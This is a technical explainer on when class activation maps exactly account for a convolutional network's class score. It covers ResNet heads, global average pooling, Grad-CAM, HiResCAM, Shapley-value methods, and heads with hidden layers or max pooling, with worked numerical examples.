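# When a class activation map exactly explains a convolutional network's class score

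## What a class activation map is and what makes it exact

A class activation map is a coarse grid of numbers covering an image. The map belongs to one class, such as "dog", and each number is the contribution of one region of the image to the score that a convolutional neural network computed for that class. A convolutional neural network is an image-processing program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Training on labelled examples sets their values. People usually view the map as a heatmap over the image to check what the network relies on. Networks sometimes rely on the wrong things. In *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, Draelos and Carin (2020) cite one model that recognised horses by a copyright watermark and another that detected pneumonia by metal tokens.

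In some networks, the values in a class activation map average exactly to the class score, so the map accounts for the whole score. Other networks produce maps that omit part of the score but can look just as convincing. The difference comes from the network's last few operations.

### From an image to a score

The input is a grid of numbers, typically 224×224 pixels with three colour values each. A convolutional layer slides a small filter, perhaps 3×3 cells, across this grid. At each position, it multiplies the numbers under the filter by the filter's weights and adds up the products. Each filter produces a new grid, called a feature map or channel, with high values where the input resembles the filter's pattern. A layer has many filters, so it produces many feature maps, and the next layer applies its own filters to all of them together.

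*Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (Karjauv, 2026) describes how the grid usually gets coarser in deeper layers while the channels respond to more specific things. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced the ResNet family, in which the grid shrinks from 224×224 to 112×112 and eventually to 7×7. The 7×7 grid has 512 channels in the versions with 18 and 34 layers, and 2,048 in those with 50 or more, so each of its 49 cells holds 2,048 numbers in a ResNet-50. We write $A_k(x,y)$ for the value of channel $k$ at cell $(x,y)$. A cell corresponds roughly to a patch of 32×32 pixels, but its values also depend on pixels well outside that patch because the filters of successive layers overlap.

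Three operations used alongside convolutions matter for the rest of this report. A bias is a fixed number that a layer adds to its output whatever the input. After training, batch normalisation multiplies each channel by a fixed scale and adds a fixed offset. A ReLU (rectified linear unit) keeps positive values and sets negative ones to zero.

During training, batch normalisation rescales each channel using the mean and variance of the current batch of images. The finished network uses saved averages of those figures instead, as *Revisit Batch Normalization* (2018) explains. *Batch Normalization* (2015), which introduced the method, describes the result as "simply a linear transform". This description is slightly loose, because a strictly linear operation turns an input of zero into an output of zero, and this one does not. The part of a layer's output that does not scale with its input is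 its offset. Biases and the shift in batch normalisation are both offsets, and they cause much of the difficulty in making a class activation map exact.

The classifier head is everything between the last feature maps and the class scores. Older networks strung all the values of the feature maps into one long list and passed it through several fully connected layers, in which every input has its own weight for every output. *Network In Network* (2013) proposed global average pooling (GAP) in their place: replace each feature map by its mean over all cells. GAP has no weights of its own, so it cannot overfit, and it makes the result less sensitive to where in the picture an object stands. In that 2013 design each class had its own feature map, and the means went straight to the final step. ResNets put one linear layer in between. For class $c$ this layer multiplies the mean $\bar{A}_k$ of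 each channel by a weight $w_k^c$, adds up the products and adds a bias $b_c$:

$$s_c = \sum_k w_k^c \bar{A}_k + b_c$$

The number $s_c$ is the class's logit, or class score. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Three classes with logits 2, 1 and 0 get probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%. A class activation map explains the logit rather than the probability.

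### The map that Zhou and colleagues proposed

GAP discards position, and yet the weights that follow it can recover position. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, made this observation at MIT while working on object localisation, the task of drawing a box around the object in a picture. Boxes are expensive to collect, and they wanted to manage with image-level labels alone ("this picture contains a hen"). Their idea was to take the weights of the linear layer, which the network applies to the pooled means, and apply them to the feature maps before pooling:

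$$M_c(x,y) = \sum_k w_k^c A_k(x,y)$$

This grid is the class activation map (CAM). A channel with a large positive weight for "hen" raises the map's values wherever it is active, and a channel with a negative weight lowers them.

To test it, they rebuilt AlexNet, VGGnet and GoogLeNet, three well-known networks of the time. They removed the fully connected layers and some of the late convolutional ones, so that the final grid kept a resolution of 13×13 or 14×14. They then added a convolutional layer with 1,024 channels, a GAP layer and a softmax layer, and trained the result further on the 1.3 million labelled images of the ImageNet challenge. To get a box from a map, they kept the cells above 20% of the map's maximum and drew the box around the largest connected patch. The best network, with some extra rules for choosing among boxes, had a top-5 localisation error of 37.1% (42.9% without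 those rules). When trained with real boxes, AlexNet had an error of 34.2% and GoogLeNet 26.7%. The rebuilding also made plain classification somewhat less accurate, with GoogLeNet's top-1 error rising from 31.9% to 35.0%.

Zhou and colleagues were aiming at localisation, but they also showed a stronger result, that the class score equals the sum of the map over all cells. To simplify the derivation, they wrote the pooling step as a sum, although GAP takes a mean, and set the bias to zero because, they said, it had little or no effect on classification.

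The sum and the mean differ by a constant factor, the number of cells, which is 49 on a 7×7 grid. The factor leaves the look of the heatmap unchanged, but it matters as soon as anyone compares the map with the logit. The convention from here on is the mean, as in Draelos and Carin and in *Keep CALM and Improve Visual Feature Attribution* (2021). It matches what a ResNet computes, and it still holds when a larger input image produces a larger grid. With $N$ cells, a map is exact when

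$$s_c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x,y} M_c(x,y)$$

For example, suppose a toy network has two channels on a 2×2 grid. The first channel has the values 4, 0, 0, 0 and the second has 1 in every cell, so both have a mean of 1. The class weights are 2 and −1 and there is no bias, so the logit is 2 − 1 = 1. The map has the values 7, −1, −1, −1, and their mean is also 1.

An exact map must also be computed cell by cell, so that each entry depends on the feature values at its own cell. Without this condition, a grid with the value 1 in all four cells would count as exact, because it also averages to the logit. Anyone can make such a grid for any network by copying the logit into every cell, and it carries no information about location.

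### Four things that go by the name of faithfulness

Papers on heatmaps often call a method "faithful to the model", but they use the phrase for at least four different properties. Exactness, as just defined, is the strictest of these numerically, because the mean of the map must equal the logit.

A map can also be exact up to a constant, which is a slightly weaker property. If the toy network has a bias of 0.5, the logit becomes 1.5 while the map still averages to 1, and this difference of 0.5 is the same for every image. *CNN Attention Guidance for Improved Orthopedics Radiographic Fracture Classification* (2022) writes the relation in this form, with the logits equal to the mean of the map plus the bias. Karjauv adds the bias to every cell, which makes the mean of the map equal the logit.

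For Draelos and Carin, a faithful map highlights only the locations that the model used for its prediction. If a network recognises trains by the tracks, a faithful map has to highlight the tracks, and a map that neatly covers the train is wrong. They conclude that overlap with the object's outline cannot measure faithfulness, so the low localisation errors of Zhou and colleagues are not evidence that a map is faithful. A person cannot draw the correct map by hand either, because that would require already knowing which regions the network used. Draelos and Carin therefore rely on mathematical proof that a given method is faithful for a given type of network.

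A map can highlight only cells that raised the class score without being exact. Setting the toy map's three negative cells to zero gives 7, 0, 0, 0. The map still highlights only a cell that raised the score, but its mean is now 1.75 while the logit is 1, because the map omits the negative contributions of the other three cells.

In the remaining, experimental sense, a map is faithful if the network's output changes a lot when someone deletes or inserts the pixels that the map ranks highest. For instance, Berens (2025), in *Soft-CAM*, removes the top-ranked patches of medical images step by step and records the change in the model's confidence. Such a test measures how well a method does on a particular set of images and can be used to rank methods, but it cannot establish that a map accounts for the whole score.

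Exactness is the standard from here on, largely because algebra can settle whether a map meets it. The head of a network is a short formula, and the claim that the map averages to the logit covers every set of values the feature maps could take. The claim can be proved by rearranging the formula or refuted with one counterexample, which can be a 2×2 grid made up by hand. For GAP with a single linear layer, Boubekki and Clemmensen (2026) prove it in one line in *Post-hoc Self-explanation of CNNs* by swapping the order of averaging and weighting. Settling the claim requires no annotators or test images, although anyone with a trained network can check the result by computing the map's average and the logit, which should agree to within rounding error. Where the equality fails, the difference between the two gives the size of the error in the same units as the logit, a measure that the highlighting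 standard of Draelos and Carin does not provide.

The standard also covers only the step from the last feature maps to the logit, not how the feature maps arose from the pixels. Karjauv points out that neighbouring cells share context because their filters overlap, so a high value in one cell can be partly due to an object in a cell beside it.

### The end of a ResNet, in order

Draelos and Carin list ResNets among the networks with the "CAM architecture", meaning convolutional layers, then GAP, then one fully connected layer. Zhou and colleagues likewise define the map on the feature maps of "the last convolutional layer". For a ResNet these descriptions pass over several operations between the last convolution and the pooling. A ResNet consists of blocks, and each block has a skip connection, a path that carries the block's input around its convolutions and adds it to their output. He and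 colleagues place batch normalisation directly after each convolution, and the block's final ReLU after the addition. PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.models.resnet*, a widely used implementation, has the same order. For a ResNet-50 and an input of 224×224 pixels, the network ends like this:

1. The last convolution, which has no bias, produces 2,048 channels on a 7×7 grid.
2. Batch normalisation multiplies each channel by a fixed scale and adds a fixed offset.
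3. The skip connection adds the output of the previous block, cell by cell and channel by channel.
4. The ReLU sets all negative values to zero.
5. GAP replaces each channel by its mean, which leaves 2,048 numbers.
6. The linear layer multiplies these by its weights and adds a bias for each class, which gives 1,000 logits.

Whether the map is exact depends on which step in this list the feature maps are taken from. The outputs of steps 1 to 4 all have the same shape, so the CAM formula runs without error on any of them, and it generally gives four different maps. After step 4, only the pooling and the linear layer remain between the feature maps and the logit. After step 3, the ReLU has not yet been applied. After step 1, the values also lack the batch normalisation offset and everything the skip connection adds.

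In PyTorch's code, the addition and the ReLU overwrite the batch-normalised values in memory. If a program stores a reference to the output of step 2 instead of a copy, and computes the map after the network has finished, it will use the values from step 4.

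## Global average pooling followed by one linear layer

A ResNet ends with GAP and one linear layer, steps 5 and 6 in the list above. For a head made of just these two steps, and with the final bias left out for now, the class activation map is exact. The proof starts from the linear layer:

$$s_c = \sum_k w_k^c \bar{A}_k$$

Each $\bar{A}_k$ is a mean over $N$ cells, so the pooling formula can go in its place:

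$$s_c = \sum_k w_k^c \left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{x,y} A_k(x,y)\right)$$

The right-hand side adds up one product for every combination of channel and cell. The order of addition makes no difference to the total, so the sum over channels can come first:

$$s_c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x,y}\sum_k w_k^c A_k(x,y) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x,y} M_c(x,y)$$

The inner sum is the class activation map, and the logit is its mean.

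The swap works because both operations are linear, meaning that each multiplies its inputs by fixed numbers and adds the results. A ReLU between the pooling and the linear layer would prevent the swap, because a ReLU's effect on a sum depends on the whole sum, not on each term separately. The right side is a plain mean because GAP gives every cell the same weight, $1/N$. A pooling layer that counted central cells twice would still be linear and allow the swap, but the logit would then be a weighted mean of the map, which generally differs from the plain mean.

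The proof holds however the network computes its feature maps. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) also divides the network at the feature maps, describing the part before them as very complicated and the part after them as "just a linear model".

### The equality in numbers

Take two channels on a 2×2 grid, with class weights 2 and −1:

$$A_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 2 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

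Both channels have a mean of 1, so the logit is 2 × 1 − 1 × 1 = 1. The map is

$$M_c = 2A_1 - A_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 8 & 0 \\ -2 & -2 \end{pmatrix}$$

and its mean is (8 + 0 − 2 − 2)/4 = 1.

The toy network in the previous section had the same class weights, pooled values and logit as this example, but a different map. The linear layer receives only the pooled values, so the two inputs would get the same score for every class. The map shows where the evidence lay, but at this stage of the network its location does not affect the score, so shuffling the cells of the final grid would leave the score unchanged.

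### Weighting first and averaging second

A network can also apply the linear layer before the pooling, as a 1×1 convolution, whose filters each cover all the channels of a single cell. With one filter per class and the weights $w_k^c$, the convolution computes $M_c(x,y) = \sum_k w_k^c A_k(x,y)$ at every cell. Averaging each of these maps then gives the logits. A 1×1 convolution used this way is a class-evidence layer, and Berens's Soft-CAM relies on one.

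Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Complementary Learning for Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, proved that the two orders give the same logits and maps given the same weights, again ignoring the bias. They needed the map during training. Their network has two classifiers on top of shared feature maps. At each training step, the first classifier's map shows which region that classifier relies on most, the network sets the features in that region to zero, and the second classifier has to recognise the object from what remains. With a class-evidence layer, the first classifier produces the map as it runs, so no extra step is needed.

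The two versions are equivalent when they have the same weights. Zhang and colleagues note that when they trained the two separately, the maps highlighted the same regions but differed marginally, because training involves chance and ends at slightly different weights. Someone who already has a trained ResNet can avoid this by copying the linear layer's weights into the convolution, after which the logits agree to within rounding error. Weighting before pooling takes more arithmetic, but it produces the maps for all classes at once. With 2,048 channels and 1,000 classes, weighting after pooling requires about 2 million multiplications, and weighting before pooling on a 7×7 grid requires 49 times as many, about 100 million.

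### Why the right total is not enough

Many maps have the right mean. Take the map from the example and add any pattern whose own mean is zero, say −8 and 8 in the top row and zeros below. The result is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 8 \\ -2 & -2 \end{pmatrix}$$

which still averages to 1. It credits the whole positive contribution to the top right cell, where both channels are zero.

The CAM is almost the only map that has the right total and whose entries each use only the features at their own cell. Suppose some map meets both conditions for all possible feature values. If the features at one cell change by amounts $d_k$ and those at the other cells stay the same, the logit changes by $\frac{1}{N}\sum_k w_k^c d_k$. The entries for the other cells cannot change, because their features have not, so the entry for this cell must change by $\sum_k w_k^c d_k$, just as the CAM's entry does. The map can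 therefore differ from the CAM only by a pattern that has a mean of zero and is the same for every image. If we also require an entry of zero for any cell whose features are all zero, the map must be the CAM.

This gives each entry a meaning that anyone can test. Set all the features at one cell to zero and run the last two steps again. The logit falls by exactly

$$\frac{M_c(x,y)}{N}$$

In the example, zeroing the top left cell leaves pooled values of 0 and 1 and a logit of −1, a fall of 2, which is 8/4. Zeroing the bottom left cell instead gives pooled values of 1 and 0.5 and a logit of 1.5, a rise of 0.5, which matches the entry of −2. Zeroing both cells lowers the logit by 1.5, the sum of the two changes.

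The test applies to the final feature maps, so it is not equivalent to painting over a patch of the photograph. Each cell depends on pixels outside its own patch, and a blank patch does not generally produce features of zero. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* calls the step from cells to image pixels "a huge leap of trust", but explains that people take it because convolutional networks roughly preserve location.

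### Grad-CAM and HiResCAM give the same map here

Two well-known methods for making such maps start from the gradient, which measures how much the logit changes per unit change in a single feature value. Grad-CAM, which extends class activation maps to networks with other kinds of heads, averages the gradient over all cells of a channel and uses the average as the channel's weight. In those networks, the averaging can make the map highlight places the model did not use. Draelos and Carin designed HiResCAM to avoid this problem by multiplying the gradient by the feature value in each cell and then summing over channels.

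For GAP and one linear layer, the gradient follows directly from the formula for the logit:

$$\frac{\partial s_c}{\partial A_k(x,y)} = \frac{w_k^c}{N}$$

It is the same at every cell of a channel. Averaging it therefore changes nothing, and both methods produce

$$\sum_k \frac{w_k^c}{N} A_k(x,y) = \frac{M_c(x,y)}{N}$$

In the example, the gradients are 0.5 for the first channel and −0.25 for the second, and both methods give 2, 0, −0.5 and −0.5. These values sum to the logit, whereas the CAM's values average to it. *Grad-CAM* (2016) proves the relation for that method in an appendix and notes that the constant factor drops out when the map is rescaled for display. Draelos and Carin prove it for HiResCAM and conclude that the three methods produce identical explanations for this kind of network.

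Because Grad-CAM and HiResCAM produce the same heatmap on an ordinary ResNet or DenseNet, Draelos and Carin built variants of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 without GAP to show how the methods differ. The problem they found in Grad-CAM therefore does not affect a network that ends in GAP and one linear layer, provided that Grad-CAM uses the feature maps that go straight into the pooling. At an earlier layer, the gradient generally varies from cell to cell, so the two methods produce different heatmaps.

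### Each cell's share as a Shapley value

Game theory has a standard way of dividing a joint result among the players who produced it, the Shapley value. Let the players join a group one at a time in random order, and record how much the group's payoff rises when a given player joins. The average rise over all possible orders is that player's Shapley value. It is the only rule that meets four conditions:

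- A player who never changes the payoff gets nothing.
- Two players who always have the same effect get the same share.
- The shares add up to the payoff of the full group minus the payoff of the empty one.
- If the payoff is a weighted sum of two other payoffs, each share is the same weighted sum of the shares in those two games.

Cai (2025), in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, applies Shapley values to class activation maps. Each cell is a player, an absent cell has all its channels set to zero, and the payoff can be the logit. For GAP and one linear layer, adding a cell changes the logit by $M_c(x,y)/N$ regardless of which cells are already present, so the cell's Shapley value, its average contribution over all orders, is also $M_c(x,y)/N$. Without a bias, the logit is zero when all cells are absent, and the Shapley values add up to $s_c$.

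The same result follows from older formulas for linear models. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) gives the Shapley value of an input to a linear model with independent inputs as its weight times the difference between the input and its average. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) also gives a closed form, based on the weights, the input and a chosen baseline. Here each feature $A_k(x,y)$ has weight $w_k^c/N$, so with a baseline of zero its Shapley value is $w_k^c A_k(x,y)/N$. Adding these values over the channels of a cell again gives $M_c(x,y)/N$.

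For nonlinear heads, Cai approximates the payoff linearly around the full feature maps, and the resulting share is gradient times activation, the HiResCAM formula. This approximation is exact when the head is linear. Cai's refinement, ShapleyCAM, also accounts for curvature. A linear head has no curvature, so the refinement changes nothing when the payoff is the logit. Cai's experiments used a payoff that adds the logarithm of the class probability to the logit, which introduces some curvature, but the refinement still made almost no difference. On a ResNet-50, with the feature maps just before the pooling, the average drop in the model's confidence when it received only the highlighted parts of an image was 13.85% with the refinement and 13.84% without it. Random channel weights gave a drop of 67.35%.

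All of this depends on using zero as the baseline. *Shap-CAM* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2022) also treats cells as players, but it replaces an absent cell with the average value of the feature map and uses the class probability as the payoff. If that average is the mean of each channel, replacing every cell leaves the pooled values unchanged. In a network with GAP, the full and empty groups then have the same probability, so the shares add up to zero. With the logit as the payoff, each cell's share would be $(M_c(x,y) - s_c)/N$, which gives 1.75, −0.25, −0.75 and −0.75 in the example. The cells rank the same as in the CAM, but the values now measure how far each cell is above or below the average cell, and they no longer add up to the logit.

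Zheng and colleagues chose the Shapley value because it handles interactions, such as two cells that raise the confidence only when both are present. The number of evaluations needed to compute it exactly doubles with each additional cell, so they estimate it from a random sample of orderings of the cells. Under GAP and one linear layer, cells do not interact in the logit, so any single ordering gives the exact value.

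The condition that shares add up to the total is also called completeness, and *Keep CALM and Improve Visual Feature Attribution* lists it among the requirements that CAM fails. The paper compares the class probability with the sum of the map as people usually display it, with negative values removed and the rest divided by the maximum. The unprocessed map does meet the condition for the logit.

### Shapley values for channels are a different matter

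Jung and Oh (2021), in *Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping*, also use Shapley values, but with channels as the players. They observe that most methods in this family add up the same feature maps and differ only in the weight they give each channel. Their method, LIFT-CAM, weights each channel by its Shapley value, with an absent channel set to zero everywhere. They estimate this value with DeepLIFT, which works back from the score in a single pass, tracing the difference between the actual features and a reference.

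For a linear head, Jung and Oh prove that the estimate is exact. With GAP, the value of channel $k$ is $w_k^c \bar{A}_k$, and these values add up to the logit. The LIFT-CAM map then multiplies them by the feature maps once more:

$$\sum_k w_k^c \bar{A}_k A_k(x,y)$$

The LIFT-CAM map differs from the CAM because each channel is also multiplied by its own mean. The two maps agree in the example only because both means are 1. If the 4 in the first channel becomes an 8, the means are 2 and 1 and the logit is 3. The CAM is then 16, 0, −2, −2, and its mean is also 3. The LIFT-CAM map is 32, 0, −2, −2, with a mean of 7, so it is not exact even though the channel values are exact Shapley values.

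LIFT-CAM did better than Grad-CAM when Jung and Oh compared them on a ResNet-50 with 1,000 ImageNet images. When the network received only the highlighted parts of each image, its confidence dropped by an average of 13.21% for LIFT-CAM and 15.80% for Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM should equal the CAM on this network, so LIFT-CAM's inexact map appears to do better than the exact one. However, the same comparison includes XGrad-CAM, which weights the gradients by the activations before averaging them. With a linear head, all gradients in a channel are equal, so XGrad-CAM should also reduce to the CAM and score the same as Grad-CAM. Its reported drop is 13.36%, so something other than the formulas must explain the difference. If XGrad-CAM's figure is the right one for the CAM, LIFT-CAM's lead on this measure shrinks to 0.15 percentage points.

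## Other classifier heads: flattening, max pooling and hidden layers

The class activation map is exact because GAP gives every cell of a channel the same weight. Other heads flatten the feature maps into one list, add hidden layers after the pooling, or keep only the largest value in each channel. The plain CAM formula does not hold for any of these heads, but with flattening alone, the logit is still a sum of separate contributions from the cells.

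### A separate weight for every cell

When a single linear layer follows the flattened feature maps, it has one weight for each channel at each cell, $w_k^c(x,y)$:

$$s_c = \sum_{x,y}\sum_k w_k^c(x,y)\,A_k(x,y) + b_c$$

The inner sum is the contribution of one cell. The weights are also the gradients of the logit, so HiResCAM, which multiplies gradient and feature value cell by cell, produces exactly these inner sums. They add up to the logit minus the bias, so the HiResCAM map, multiplied by $N$ to fit the convention of averages, is exact up to a constant. Setting a cell's features to zero lowers the logit by that cell's HiResCAM value, just as in the GAP case. But shuffling the cells changes the score, because each position has its own weights.

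Grad-CAM replaces all the weights of a channel by their average. Take one channel on a 2×2 grid, with no bias:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 4 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad w = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 1 & -2 \end{pmatrix}$$

The logit is 6 + 0 + 0 − 4 = 2, and HiResCAM gives these four products as its map. The average weight is 0.5, so Grad-CAM gives

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

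Its highest value is in the top right cell, which the network multiplies by zero. The bottom right cell lowered the score by 4 but has a positive value. The total is also wrong, at 4 instead of 2.

The size of the error in the total follows from the averaging. For each channel, Grad-CAM multiplies the mean weight by the sum of the features, whereas the logit contains the sum of the products. The difference is a covariance, which measures whether the channel tends to be active in the cells where its weight is high:

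$$s_c - b_c - \sum_{x,y} \text{Grad-CAM}(x,y) = N \sum_k \mathrm{Cov}(w_k^c, A_k)$$

In the example, the covariance is −0.5, and multiplying it by four gives the difference of −2. Because the covariance depends on the features, the error changes from image to image, so no fixed correction can remove it.

A map can add up to the correct class score and still peak in the wrong cell. XGrad-CAM, which Fu, Hu and colleagues proposed in *Axiom-based Grad-CAM* (2020), aims for "conservation", meaning that the map's values should add up to the class score. It averages the gradients with the activations as weights. In the example, the average is (2×3 + 4×0 + 0×1 + 2×(−2))/8 = 0.25, which gives a map of 0.5, 1, 0, 0.5. These values add up to 2, the correct logit, but the peak is still in the cell that the network ignores. As Draelos and Carin point out about Grad-CAM, a single weight per channel can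 only rescale the channel's pattern or flip its sign, so it cannot change one cell relative to another.

Draelos and Carin guarantee that HiResCAM highlights all the locations that raised the class score, as long as the network ends in one fully connected layer and the map uses the last convolutional layer. They do not claim this for earlier layers or for heads with several fully connected layers.

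### How much the averaging matters on real images

Draelos and Carin built two test networks from the convolutional layers of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121, already trained on ImageNet. They added a new convolutional layer with 512 filters of 2×2 cells to each, followed by one fully connected layer. They trained both networks further on 7,087 images from PASCAL VOC 2012 and an extension of it, using only labels for 20 classes of everyday objects. They tested on 1,449 images for which the dataset also supplies object outlines.

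They first measured the L2 distance (the square root of the summed squared differences) between each map and the locations the model used. The mean distance for Grad-CAM ranged from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for aeroplanes, both on the ResNet variant. For HiResCAM it was 0 in every class on both networks.

That zero follows from the definition of the ground truth, because the "locations the model used" are the products of weights and features, which are the HiResCAM map itself. The experiment therefore measures how far Grad-CAM departs from HiResCAM. The distances are not in units of the logit, so we can't tell from them how much of the score Grad-CAM put in the wrong place.

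Overall, Grad-CAM's maps overlapped the objects more than HiResCAM's did. Draelos and Carin turned each map into a region by keeping the cells above a threshold, and compared the region with the object's outline by intersection over union (IoU), the shared area divided by the combined area. They chose the best threshold separately for each method, class and network. Overall IoU was 31.8% for Grad-CAM and 29.1% for HiResCAM on the ResNet variant, and 29.4% and 28.9% on the DenseNet variant. HiResCAM had the higher IoU in 5 of the 20 classes on the ResNet variant and 9 on the DenseNet variant.

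Overlap with the object does not measure faithfulness, since the map with a provable error has the greater overlap. Draelos and Carin reject overlap as a measure because a classifier can rely on something other than the object, such as the tracks instead of the train. Asking people how well a heatmap fits the object has the same flaw, because they are in effect estimating the overlap by eye.

Draelos and Carin suggest that once a method has been proved faithful, the IoU between its maps and the object can be used to study the network. They take the low values here as a sign that both networks relied partly on the background. This inference is weaker than the argument before it. If a classifier used only a dog's head, a faithful map would also overlap poorly with the outline of the whole dog, and Draelos and Carin note that classifiers tend to focus on small, distinctive parts.

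A crowd-sourced comparison suggests why Grad-CAM overlaps better. For 250 pairs of an image and a class, workers saw the two maps from the ResNet variant side by side, without knowing which method made each. They judged which highlight was bigger, which was smoother or rounder, and which focused more on the named object, and could call a tie. Five workers answered each question, for 3,750 answers in total. Workers picked Grad-CAM more often than HiResCAM as bigger in 16 of the 20 classes, as smoother in all 20, and as more focused on the object in 18. For dogs, 71% of answers called the Grad-CAM highlight bigger and 14% the HiResCAM one. For potted plants, the figures were 22% and 68%.

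So the averaging usually spreads the highlight out, often covering more of the object. This can help outline objects, but it can also mislead. Draelos and Carin show chest CT scans in which Grad-CAM highlights the heart and the body wall for a finding in the lungs, while HiResCAM, applied to the same network and scan, highlights the lungs.

The two methods sometimes produce similar heatmaps. *A Comparison of Malware Image Transformations Using Grad-CAM and Hybrid Learning Models* (2026) applied both to images made from malware files and called the similarity of the heatmaps "striking" in two representative samples. Such a similarity is evidence that the averaging does little harm only when the head gives different cells different weights, because with GAP and one linear layer the maps are identical anyway.

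### Hidden layers after the pooling

A network can also keep GAP but put a hidden layer between the pooled values and the logit. *Interpretable Detection of Partial Discharge in Power Lines with Deep Learning* (Michau, Hsu and Fink, 2021) describes such a network, which uses short voltage pulses to detect damaged insulation. GAP reduces its 8 final feature maps to 8 means, a hidden layer with a ReLU turns these into 32 values, and a last linear layer combines those into one score.

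Write $v_{ik}$ and $a_i$ for the weights and bias of hidden unit $i$, and $u_i$ and $b$ for the weights and bias of the last layer. The score is

$$s = b + \sum_i u_i\,\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(a_i + \sum_k v_{ik}\bar{A}_k\Big)$$

For any one input, each ReLU either passes its value on unchanged or outputs zero. Let $\delta_i$ be 1 if unit $i$ is on and 0 if it is off. The score can then be rearranged:

$$s = \sum_k \Big(\sum_i u_i\delta_i v_{ik}\Big)\bar{A}_k + \Big(b + \sum_i u_i\delta_i a_i\Big)$$

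The first bracket is an effective weight for channel $k$, and the second is a leftover offset. As long as no unit switches on or off, the head is affine, meaning that its output is a fixed weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) covers the general case. Networks built from linear layers and ReLUs are continuous functions made of affine pieces, and the network's weights determine the slope and offset of each piece.

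Putting the effective weights into the CAM formula gives the same map as Grad-CAM and HiResCAM, up to the factor $1/N$, because GAP still makes the gradient equal in all cells of a channel. The mean of the map differs from the logit by the leftover offset. This offset depends on which units are on, so the map is not exact even up to a constant.

Suppose a head has one channel, one hidden unit with a bias of −2, all other weights equal to 1 and no final bias. The feature map has the values 6, 6, 0, 0. Its mean is 3, so the logit is 3 − 2 = 1. The class activation map is also 6, 6, 0, 0, and the leftover offset is −2. If we set one of the active cells to zero, the mean drops to 1.5, the hidden unit switches off, and the logit, the effective weight and the leftover offset all become 0.

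Michau and colleagues add the leftover offset to every cell so that the map averages to the score. In the example this gives 4, 4, −2, −2, with a mean of 1. The mean equals the score for every input, but each entry now depends on which hidden units are active, and therefore on the features in all the other cells. The two empty cells also get −2 each.

No exact map exists for a head like this one, because the cells interact. In an exact map, each entry depends only on its own cell, so zeroing two cells must change the logit by the sum of the two separate changes. Here, zeroing either active cell lowers the logit by 1, but zeroing both also lowers it by 1, not 2.

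Removing the biases removes the leftover offset but not the interaction. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) proves that the output of a ReLU network without biases equals the sum of its input values, each multiplied by its gradient. So in a head without biases, the HiResCAM values add up to the logit even with hidden layers. For networks with biases, the paper's method, FullGrad, also adds each bias multiplied by its gradient. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) notes that the practical implementation drops the bias terms of the fully connected layers, so the equality holds for the formula but not for the heatmaps people see.

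The leftover offset can be large. *Instance-wise Linearization of Neural Network for Model Interpretation* (2023) split the predictions of whole networks into a part proportional to the input and an offset. In one comparison, dropping the offset changed few predicted labels (flip rates of 0.0082 and 0.0012), but in other networks the offset dominated the prediction. These results cover every layer from the pixels on, so the offset of a head with a single hidden layer may be much smaller. Subtracting the mean of the map from the logit gives the offset for a trained network.

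Deleting the hidden layer would make the map exact up to a constant, but it can reduce accuracy. Michau and colleagues tested this on 1,740 held-out recordings, of which 141 came from damaged lines. With their best decision rule, the network detected 95.7% of the damaged recordings (about 135) with the hidden layer and 81.6% (about 115) without it. False alarms were somewhat less common without it. The Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for guessing, fell from 0.817 to 0.775 when the hidden layer was removed. Removing GAP instead of the hidden layer lowered it to 0.616.

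### Global max pooling

Global max pooling replaces each feature map by its largest value. *Global Weighted Average Pooling Bridges Pixel-level Localization and Image-level Classification* (2018) credits Oquab and colleagues with first using it to train one network for both classification and localisation. If a linear layer follows, the logit without the bias is

$$s_c = \sum_k w_k^c \max_{x,y} A_k(x,y)$$

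With global max pooling, only the largest value in each channel affects the logit, and its location can differ between channels. The two channels from the GAP section have values 4, 0, 0, 0 and 0, 0, 2, 2, with class weights 2 and −1. Their largest values are 4 and 2, so the logit is 8 − 2 = 6. The CAM formula still gives 8, 0, −2, −2, which has a mean of 1, not 6.

The gradient is $w_k^c$ at the cell that holds a channel's maximum and zero elsewhere. HiResCAM therefore assigns 8 to the top left cell and −2 to one of the two tied cells at the bottom, for a total of 6. Grad-CAM averages each channel's gradient to $w_k^c/N$, the same weight as under GAP. The resulting map is 2, 0, −0.5, −0.5, which sums to 1. Two networks with the same features and weights therefore get the same Grad-CAM map under average and max pooling, although their logits are 1 with the average and 6 with the maximum.

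The HiResCAM map has the right total here, but it is not exact, because whether max pooling selects a cell depends on the values in the other cells. Zeroing one of the tied cells leaves the logit at 6, since the other still holds a 2, but zeroing both raises it to 8. As with hidden layers, the effects of the two cells are not additive, so no exact map exists.

Zhou and colleagues compared the two kinds of pooling by training a version of GoogLeNet with each. Classification was similar, with a top-1 error of 35.0% for average pooling and 35.6% for max pooling. Average pooling produced better bounding boxes, with a top-5 localisation error of 43.0% against 45.3%. They had expected this because, under average pooling, every cell with a low value pulls the mean down, so training favours responding to all the distinctive parts of an object. Under max pooling, one strong response is enough, and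 the rest of the object doesn't affect the score. The experiment compares the features that each kind of training produces, so even better boxes from max pooling would not have made the CAM formula correct for it.

Log-sum-exp pooling is a compromise between average and max pooling. It averages the exponentials of the values and takes the logarithm, with an adjustable setting that moves the result towards the mean or the maximum. Between these extremes it is nonlinear, so the cells interact here too.

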